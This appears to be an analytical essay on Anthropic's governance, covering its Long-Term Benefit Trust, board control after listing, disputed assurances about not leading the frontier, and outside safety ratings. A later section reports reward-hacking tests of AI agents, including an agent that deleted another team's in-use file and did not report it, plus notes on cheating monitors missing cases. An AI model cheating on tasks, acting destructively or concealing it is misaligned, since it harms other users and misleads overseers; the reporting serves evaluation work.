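Suppose a Gulf fund offered $10 billion on condition that Anthropic train its models in Abu Dhabi, and the trustees objected. They could not veto the deal, so they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to vote against it, or replace them with people who would. This gives the trust real power only if it has chosen a majority of the board, because otherwise the other directors can outvote the ones it chose.

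From the beginning, critics asked whether stockholders could take even this power away, since a supermajority of undisclosed size could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who had advised on the design, wrote that the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. They also described two ways to change the trust with the trustees' consent. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.

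AI Lab Watch wrote that it could not assess the supermajority requirement without knowing the percentages. Amazon and Google might already own most of the stock needed to meet it. AI Lab Watch argued that stockholders might not have to use this power, because trustees who expected to lose their authority might never challenge them. Morley and colleagues had also written that certain long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but AI Lab Watch could not tell what that meant. It suggested that Anthropic publish the percentages, or at least let an auditor read the agreement and report on it. It could think of few reasons to keep the terms secret unless they were weak.

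That last inference goes too far, since companies keep many contracts private out of habit or on their lawyers' advice. But Anthropic had the burden of proof because it had offered the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit.

In October 2026, three years after Anthropic described the trust in detail, loops found that the trust agreement was still unpublished. The company's public charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. The charter also mentioned a separate unpublished voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. Loops thought it might limit which directors the trustees could choose.

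### A majority for a few weeks

The trust was slow to use its main power, electing directors. Vox had reported in 2023 that the trust would elect a director that autumn, but its first choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, did not join the board until about the middle of 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. When Anthropic accepted Qatar's investment that September, the trust was entitled to choose three of the five directors but had chosen only two, who could not have blocked the investment without another director's support.

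In February 2026 Anthropic enlarged the board to seven and gave the trust the right to elect four of them. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined that month. In April the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and its choices then held four of the seven seats. This was within the four years that Anthropic had originally allowed. That majority ended in May, when Kreps resigned, and by early October the trust had not replaced him.

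That left six directors. The trust had chosen Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. The holders of ordinary shares had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the board split evenly, the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided a dispute between the trust's three directors and the other three.

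No public record shows the trust's directors opposing Amodei over Gulf money or anything else. They owe their duties to the company and don't have to vote together. They might have agreed with him, or changed his plans in private. But the trust can't take much credit for restraining the company, because it lacked a board majority for nearly all of its first three years. It could have avoided part of that delay by filling the empty seats it controlled.

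### Control after the stock market listing

The October registration statement contains much more information about who controls Anthropic than the company's earlier accounts did. It is also better evidence, because misleading investors in such a document can bring heavy legal penalties. The table sets out the five classes of stock, as described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

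| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the co-founders among others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
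| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The co-founders' single share can decide the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. Issuing more stock does not dilute that share. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". MGX could not have gained control of the company, however many Class A shares it bought in the listing.

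Investors lost some influence in the process. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares chose one director. Earlier versions of the charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve matters on a confidential list. The new structure gives investors no seat of their own. It also largely addresses AI Lab Watch's fear about Amazon and Google. Zinner reports that they own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares are Class N, which has no general vote. 24/7 Wall St. noted that each owns more of the company than the co-founders' combined 12.6%.

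The co-founders gained the influence that investors lost. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing them, if the employees side with them, to overrule the trust, which is meant to oversee the company independently. Some of these employees joined because they worry about AI, and they might stop a misguided trust from doing damage. But they are also paid partly in shares, which might tempt them to use the same vote to get rid of a trust that wanted to delay a profitable model.

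The co-founders also have a financial interest. Their combined stake was worth $138.9 billion at the offer price of $83, or nearly $20 billion each. Each has promised to give away 80% of their share, which would still leave them about $4 billion apiece. The promise weakens their financial motive to rush, but it may give them a more respectable motive to do so, because a higher share price would mean more money for the causes they support.

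The co-founders' control has two limits. If they cannot reach a majority, their share of the vote follows that of the Class A holders, who then decide the outcome. The co-founders' share lapses if the group has fewer than three of them for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that.

For now, the trust's four seats are formally a majority of the board, but Zinner notes that one of the four choices requires an additional approval, so the trust cannot count on filling a majority by itself. It does fully control its own membership. The trustees elect new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

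When Anthropic filed in October, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Cuéllar was no longer a trustee. Anthropic says the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four made a career in it, whereas the first trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

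People with this experience may be well suited to choosing directors and standing up to a chief executive or a foreign investor. They are less clearly suited to the task Anthropic added in February 2026, when it gave the trust a say over releases that the company justifies by pointing to similar risks from rivals' models. The trustees would have to decide whether the company's technical argument about a dangerous model is right, and they would need technical advice from someone who does not work for Anthropic.

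## Assurances about not leading the race, and the models released

The Gulf funds bought shares in a company openly competing to build the best AI models, but some of Anthropic's early backers thought they had invested in a more restrained one. They understood Dario Amodei to have said that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but would not release models ahead of its rivals'. Nobody has found a published promise of this kind. By November 2026, Anthropic's best public model was ahead of every competitor's. Whether Amodei broke his word depends on what he said in private several years earlier.

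### What people remember

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's first investors. He believed that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to a comment in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong discussion from April 2024. Moskovitz's own statement is no longer online, so outsiders cannot read the rest of it. It almost certainly existed, because Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, says he saw it before it disappeared. The date of the conversation behind it is not public.

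Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a fuller account that is still online. In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion from March 2024, he recalled talking to Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in training models at or beyond the frontier, but "would only release access to second-best models" and would wait for a competitor to move first, so that it could stay relevant without feeding a race. Gwern wrote this more than 16 months after the conversation and already knew what Moskovitz had said, which may have coloured his memory. He also called the arrangement a policy, which a company can change more freely than a promise.

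Mikhail Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which was also an early investor, got the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin does not say whether he heard this from Singh. The table sorts these and some weaker reports by how they became public.

| Who | What they understood | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | A commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a release | His own statement, now offline, as others quoted it |
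| Gwern | Anthropic would train at the frontier, release only second-best models and let others go first | His own comment, still online |
| Singh | The same as Moskovitz | Samin's report, with no source named |
| Some philanthropic investors and prospective employees | The same promise | Samin's report, with no names |
| Arnold | Anthropic wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race | His memory of what an employee told him in early 2023 |
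| Another forum user | Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier | The user's memory of what an employee said; the employee later denied it |

Samin originally printed Arnold's version as a direct quotation from the employee. He removed it after a reader pointed out that the words were Arnold's summary. The user who remembered "18 or 24 months" could not recall whether the employee had objected to the numbers or to the whole idea of staying behind.

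Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, had talked regularly to its senior staff before then and never heard any of them mention a commitment to stay off the frontier. He remembered coming across the idea only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. Staff did discuss being careful about when to release models, he wrote, but it was always extremely clear to him that these were "just general thoughts about strategy". Someone replied that another employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger read that employee's words in private and thought the reply misdescribed them. Other employees told Arnold that there had never been an explicit commitment, though staying off the frontier might have been a de facto priority for a time.

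These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic probably did not have a rule its staff knew about, and Hubinger is a good witness on that point. His account is much weaker evidence of what Amodei told a wealthy investor in a conversation Hubinger did not attend.

### What Anthropic put in writing

The closest thing to a public version of the assurance comes from a podcast in which Amodei said he thought "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than other organisations were building. He also thought Anthropic should avoid stirring up hype about the latest advances and do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Samin dates these remarks to March 2023, but they seem to be from a year earlier, because the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) appeared on 4 March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT.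 Amodei was giving an opinion about what the company should do, but a sympathetic listener could easily have taken it as a plan.

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, as a company following the policy Gwern described would have done. In its March 2023 essay on safety, Anthropic explained that decision but did not promise to hold back later models.

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which followed that September, tied releases to Anthropic's own safeguards rather than to its rivals' releases. In March 2024 Hubinger wrote that the company's early strategy had been "more amorphous" and that the RSP had since made it explicit. As he described it, Anthropic would write commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, and "then scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". That would allow Anthropic to release the best model in the world as long as its safeguards were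 good enough.

Some readers had understood the policy differently. One had assumed that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier, and had read the RSP as further limits on a company already holding back. Nothing in the RSP contradicted this reading. Another, who had reportedly been sharing research ideas with Anthropic, concluded that they should have read the RSP more carefully and would probably stop sharing ideas for a while.

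Staff writing also shows how much the company feared falling behind. In *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher wrote that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology", and listed a botched training run among the things that could ruin it. This is a reason for having a frontier model, but it does not by itself justify selling one before anyone else does, which is the disputed part of the assurance.

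### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. Its announcement said Opus was "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and did better than its peers on most of the common tests (carried in AIwire, 2024). Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the scores "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release.

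People who had heard about the assurance were dismayed. One argued that if Opus did not outperform its peers, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled everyone it had allowed to think it would hold back.

Opus was probably not ahead of the best model on sale. Anthropic had compared it mostly with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but OpenAI had since released improved versions, called GPT-4 Turbo. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* found that the November 2023 version beat Opus on every test for which both had scores. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4. One forum user tried both companies' models on 267 *New York Times* word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus may have led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo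 score for comparison.

Judging by these numbers, the launch was compatible with Moskovitz's version of the assurance, because of the word "meaningfully", and arguably with Gwern's. Over the next few weeks, though, one critic came to think that Opus had meaningfully advanced the frontier. The marketing was not compatible with either version. A commenter in *Anthropic AI made the right call* said that Anthropic kept advertising Claude 3 as the smartest model on the market, and argued that nobody can hold a company to a commitment if its public claims don't count as evidence. A more lenient commenter attributed the claims to the kind of exaggeration every company engages in.

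That leniency would be reasonable for most promises, but this one was meant to avoid giving rivals a reason to hurry, and rivals and their investors react to a company's claims as well as to what it has built. Amodei himself had warned against hype in 2022. Critics were upset mainly about honesty rather than danger. In a forum poll, most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had raised the risk from AI.

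### The releases since

Later releases are much clearer evidence that Anthropic did not wait for its competitors to go first. By Samin's count, it presented five launches in a year and a half as advances on the frontier: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 4 in May, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

Anthropic no longer limits itself to releasing second-best models, whatever Amodei said in 2022. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported a score of about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within days, but on 17 November the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable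 5.2 first overall and the new Astra second.

The best evidence of Anthropic's continuing restraint is its decision in April 2026 not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The company cited a leap in the model's ability to hack, and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The danger was therefore more than a sales pitch, and Anthropic gave up some revenue by waiting.

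About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This is much closer to the strategy Hubinger described than to the one Gwern remembered. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because people might misuse it, and it launched Fable 5 with protections against that misuse. It also disclosed Mythos Preview's abilities in April, so its competitors learned then what they had to match.

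### The pace of progress

A company can also drive a race by improving its models faster, regardless of when it releases them. On 5 November 2026, METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate may not apply to work with vaguer goals.

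METR also criticised Anthropic's August Risk Report for understating the acceleration. On 10 November the company told prospective shareholders that it had met the RSP's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers both expected and observed speed-ups, so this does not contradict METR's estimate, but Anthropic was more guarded than METR about the present.

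Faster progress makes it more expensive to hold back. In general,

progress withheld = (length of the wait) × (pace of progress).

Progress is now about twice as fast as before, at least on the tasks METR measured. If Anthropic ever had a policy of letting others go first, waiting three months for a rival would now withhold as much progress as waiting six months would have before. If its rivals are speeding up too, they would also gain more ground during those three months.

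Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. The redactions fit Anthropic's earlier reluctance to publish such research. They also protect its lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

### Which explanation fits

Arnold listed several possible explanations, ranging from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to an outright lie. One forum user thought the best explanation was an honest miscommunication that grew as people passed it on. Gossip could explain what the wider community believed, but not what Moskovitz and Gwern believed, since both had talked to Amodei himself.

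They could still have misunderstood him, and the number of witnesses is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who didn't hear a commitment had little reason to post about it. If, to use invented numbers, Amodei told 50 people that Anthropic would prefer not to lead, and one in ten took this as a commitment, five people would sincerely remember a promise he never made.

Amodei's podcast remarks are the kind that listeners could mistake for a promise. They express a real preference and would reassure a donor who worried about a race, but they don't commit anyone to anything. A founder who talks like this to people whose money and work he needs has some duty to make clear that he isn't making a promise.

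The dates are also consistent with Anthropic having changed its mind. One participant in the March 2024 discussion thought that until late 2022 or early 2023, when ChatGPT set off the race, Anthropic had meant not to push the frontier much. The podcast, the decision to hold Claude back and Gwern's conversation all came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The RSP, which set a different kind of limit, came afterwards. Changing strategy when circumstances change is not dishonest, but the people who had backed the old strategy deserved to hear about it.

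In 2026, Anthropic openly gave up its promise to pause training. Jared Kaplan said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. The company has made no comparable statement about leading the frontier.

The accusation of deception rests mostly on an investor pitch that leaked in 2023. In it, Anthropic wrote that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A critic argued that if Amodei was telling investors this while assuring Moskovitz that he would avoid any meaningful lead, he must have lied to one of them.

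Gwern, who had more reason than most to feel misled, saw no contradiction. He argued that a company can be too far ahead to catch without releasing its best model. He imagined two leaders that hold back improvements, then release them or cut prices whenever a newcomer spends enough to become a threat. Newcomers, expecting this, would give up. The critic doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell a clearly better product than its main competitor. Someone replied by describing a start-up, recognisably OpenAI, that had raised tens of billions while advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

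Gwern's reading is possible but strained, since most investors would read the sentence as a plan to win. The timing does more than Gwern's argument to weaken the charge of lying. The pitch became public after ChatGPT, so Amodei could have meant what he told Gwern in October 2022 and changed his plans before the company wrote the pitch. Another forum user, after talking to more people, offered to bet heavily against an innocent explanation but did not publish what those people had said.

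Amodei most likely described a real preference in terms that sounded firmer than he intended, then changed his mind once the race began. The public evidence does not show that he lied. Anthropic's later failure to clarify its position is easier to judge. From March 2024, its staff knew that an important investor believed the company had made a commitment, because they were discussing it on a public forum. Anthropic could have confirmed the commitment, denied it or announced that it had lapsed, but more than a year and a half later Samin was still asking it to do so. Whether Anthropic was right to lead is a separate question. One forum user who thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier still judged its leaders either dishonest or careless about predicting their own behaviour.

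### Papers that would settle it

Several kinds of document could decide between these explanations, and most of them probably exist.

Anthropic's internal plans for releasing models, from the summer of 2022 to the spring of 2023, would be the most useful evidence. If the October 2022 plan was to let competitors release first and a later plan dropped this, Amodei changed his mind. If Anthropic already intended to release the best model it could, he misled Gwern. If it had no settled plan, he was probably thinking aloud.

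Letters and emails to early investors would show how firmly he gave the assurance. A message telling Moskovitz that Anthropic "will not" advance the frontier would be a promise, while one saying that it "would rather not" would support the employees who remember only a general strategy. The full text of Moskovitz's deleted statement would also help, especially if it dated the conversation. If they spoke after ChatGPT's release, it would be harder to explain the assurance as an older policy that Anthropic had since abandoned. In Singh's case, FTX's bankruptcy managers took over its files, which may include what Anthropic told FTX before FTX invested.

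A forum member privately asked Hubinger, who was well placed to inquire inside Anthropic, to find out what the company had promised and to whom. The member later repeated the request in public, noting that Hubinger had not been interested the first time.

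## How outside raters compared Anthropic with its rivals

Since 2024, several outside groups have graded AI companies on safety, each using the same standard for every company. Their scorecards are the most direct evidence on whether Anthropic is better than its rivals. Anthropic came first in all four editions of the best-known scorecard, the AI Safety Index, and in each rating by SaferAI, the French non-profit that criticised its 2024 policy rewrite. But it never scored above a C+ on the Index, and SaferAI never rated its risk management as strong.

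### The AI Safety Index

Seven experts on AI and governance graded six companies for the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had attacked Anthropic over SB 1047. Anthropic received a C, and United Nations University called it the "lone bright spot".

The panel still has seven members, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey,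 which five answered. Reviewers then graded each company on the domains in their own field and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

The table shows the overall grades for five companies, with scores where available. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
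|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.23) | D (1.06) |
| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ | C | D | D |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) | D+ (1.32) |

Anthropic's score has hardly changed since the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July 2025, while its lead over OpenAI has shrunk from 0.54 points to 0.38. The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are and others smaller. In July 2026, Anthropic was 0.04 points short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+.

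The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic the best score in every domain. By July 2026 OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and using more varied outside testers. Anthropic's grades that month ranged from a B+ for information sharing to a D+ for existential safety, which tied for the industry's best grade in that domain. One reviewer called the company's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", and the panel found that none of the top three companies had an explicit safety strategy. Tegmark had told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" to see companies pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

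### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI looks more narrowly at what companies have written in their safety policies. It published its first ratings in October 2024, shortly before Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its RSP. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, SaferAI rated Anthropic highest of the six companies it assessed. It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI 0 out of 5.

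In July 2025, after the rewrite, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic scored lower than in the first round, which fits SaferAI's complaint about looser thresholds in version 2.0. But Google DeepMind's score fell too, and some of the change may come from SaferAI's new method, which used 65 criteria. On each, a company's policy scored 0% if it did not mention the practice and 100% if its version was exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

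SaferAI's researchers extended the comparison to 12 companies that December. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) again ranked Anthropic first, with 34%, nearly twice the median of 18%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. They also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so Anthropic had two-thirds of the score that the industry had already shown to be possible.

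These low percentages partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and they acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a young field. An earlier comparison by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence used 42 practices from a British government list written for AI companies, and the top score was 82%. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the criteria behind it, but the ranking of the companies depends less on which criteria are used.

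Zach Stein-Perlman produced the third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, by himself. He listed actions that could make a catastrophe less likely and used public information to score seven companies on them. In an archived copy from July 2025 (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Anthropic scored 35% for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. Google DeepMind led on planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon, with 26%, while Anthropic scored 14% and OpenAI 0%. In a later copy of the site, no company scored more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable hackers. Stein-Perlman also announced there that he had stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

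When Stein-Perlman launched this version of the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean and called the numbers guesswork. The question is fair for any of these ratings. His percentages are a knowledgeable person's opinions. They show where he thought a company was strong or weak, but they are too imprecise for the difference between 35% and 32% to be meaningful.

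### What the grades depend on

All three raters relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says this makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely doesn't disclose its practices. It also counts answering its own survey as one of the 37 indicators. Relying on disclosure probably helps Anthropic, which publishes more than most. Disclosure affects scores outside the information sharing domain too, because reviewers can give little credit for a test or safeguard they have never heard of. Without that domain, Anthropic's average lead over OpenAI, calculated from the rounded letter grades for July 2026, falls only from 0.45 points to 0.42.

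Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism that less open rivals avoid. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its own internal use of a model. It revealed that the testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute told it to assess the risks of internal use earlier.

Raters can also grade a written policy more easily than the conduct behind it. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI, which had come closer to writing down a number, got 57% for setting a risk tolerance (the most risk a company would accept), while Anthropic got 7%. A year later, the Index's reviewers found that nothing connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

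The choice of weights matters too. SaferAI divided its criteria into four parts. Identifying risks and analysing them counted for a quarter each, while treating risks and governing them made up the other half. Anthropic scored 28% on the first part, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), and 26% on the second, where it came last of five companies. It owed its overall lead to the other half. The published totals imply these averages:

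| Company | Identifying and analysing risks | Treating and governing risks | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 43% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 30.5% | 35.5% | 33% |
| Meta | 34.5% | 9.5% | 22% |

If *w* is the weight on identifying and analysing risks,

total = *w* × (first column) + (1 − *w*) × (second column).

Anthropic and OpenAI tie when *w* is about 0.68. Someone who thinks a company must understand a risk before it can manage it might reasonably choose a weight of 70%, which would put OpenAI first by a fraction of a point. Anthropic's lead over Meta is much more secure, since Meta would pass it only at a weight above 80%.

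The three scorecards also overlap. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. Its reviewers do their own grading, but first place for Anthropic on all three scorecards would still be weaker evidence than first place in three independent assessments.

Many raters also share Anthropic's view of what matters. Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch because he feared, like Anthropic's founders, that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Raters with that concern will value tests for biological weapons risks and plans for preventing or handling a loss of control over AI, and Anthropic has put much of its effort into both. The field is also small, and Karnofsky noted that many potential reviewers have friends at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute says that it chose panel members without conflicts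 of interest, and its own quarrel with Anthropic over SB 1047 makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for the grades. The panel members also don't all think alike. One attacked the industry's definition of dangerous abilities as too narrow and "out of touch with the reality of risks", and warned that companies might be promoting products as safer when the differences were marginal.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

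In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance of people in the United States, and lost the contract. That loss makes the refusal better evidence of principle than a published policy. Reviewers for the July 2026 Index credited the company with "good hard red lines" on issues such as domestic surveillance.

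The same panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The institute's report says the attack reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists pressed Dario Amodei on the company's possible role, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

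Among these experts, the dispute improved Anthropic's image as a company that will refuse a powerful customer, while the war drew attention to how much military work it had been willing to do. The reviewers may also have held Anthropic to a higher standard. They explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use. Even so, Anthropic's B- was the best grade for current harms. The views of seven specialists are a poor guide to what the wider public thought.

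### Testing the models instead

Outside raters can also compare the companies by testing their products. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The company keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios each, repeating every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

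InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

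Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is less secure than a fivefold difference suggests. Each result is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap of 3.3 points could therefore come from a single scenario in which Claude happened to cheat. One scenario cannot explain Grok's result, because its gap of nearly 47 points from Fable 5.2 would require at least 12.

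Like the Index, these results put OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead of xAI, but they reverse the order of the top two. Two of Google's models scored almost 55 points apart, so a company's grade reveals little about any one of its products. Cheating matters beyond the tasks themselves, as the title of Cawley (2026) suggests: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's own research in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

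Model tests also have gaps. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. A model's good behaviour in a test also does not show whether its developer would delay the next model if it turned out to be dangerous.

### Better grades, weaker promises

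Anthropic's Index grade for its safety framework rose from a C in July 2025 to a B- in July 2026, although the company dropped its commitment to pause in between. The reviewers knew this, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But they graded the whole policy, and they also found detailed definitions, a named officer in charge and provision for outside review. Anthropic's main rivals had retreated as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

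The grades do not measure whether a company has kept its word, so they are not enough to determine whether Anthropic's safety policy improved that year. The grades alone suggest that it did, but someone who had relied on the pause commitment would disagree.

The reviewers also could not inspect the company from the inside. The institute assumes that official statements are true, and says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights. The panel finished its work before Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters in August. The ratings are good evidence that Anthropic explains its safety work more fully than most of its rivals, and fairly good evidence that it does more of it. People deciding whether to trust the company with a dangerous model also need to know how well its safeguards work when no outsider is checking, and they still depend largely on Anthropic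 for that information.

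## Does a safety-first company in the race lower the risk?

Outside ratings compare Anthropic with its rivals, so they cannot test its founding premise. But the premise rests on claims that people can examine one at a time:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not a safety-minded company joins them.
2. Making such AI safe takes research on frontier models.
3. A company at the frontier can set norms that rivals copy and lawmakers write into law.
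4. This research and influence do more good than one more competitor does harm.
5. So a careful company should build frontier models and compete.

Anthropic has argued at length that its research and influence do good, but it has said much less about whether that good outweighs the harm of competing. People who share its fears about AI disagree with it mainly over whether it does.

### Was powerful AI coming anyway?

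The answer depends heavily on the claim that others would build superintelligence anyway. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of developing it. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it instead.

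Remmelt Ellen, a critic who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, argues that Anthropic's founders helped to make this true. He draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei told colleagues at OpenAI that the lab should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten chips a luxury. Google's leaders did not back a similar effort until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a vague goal. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

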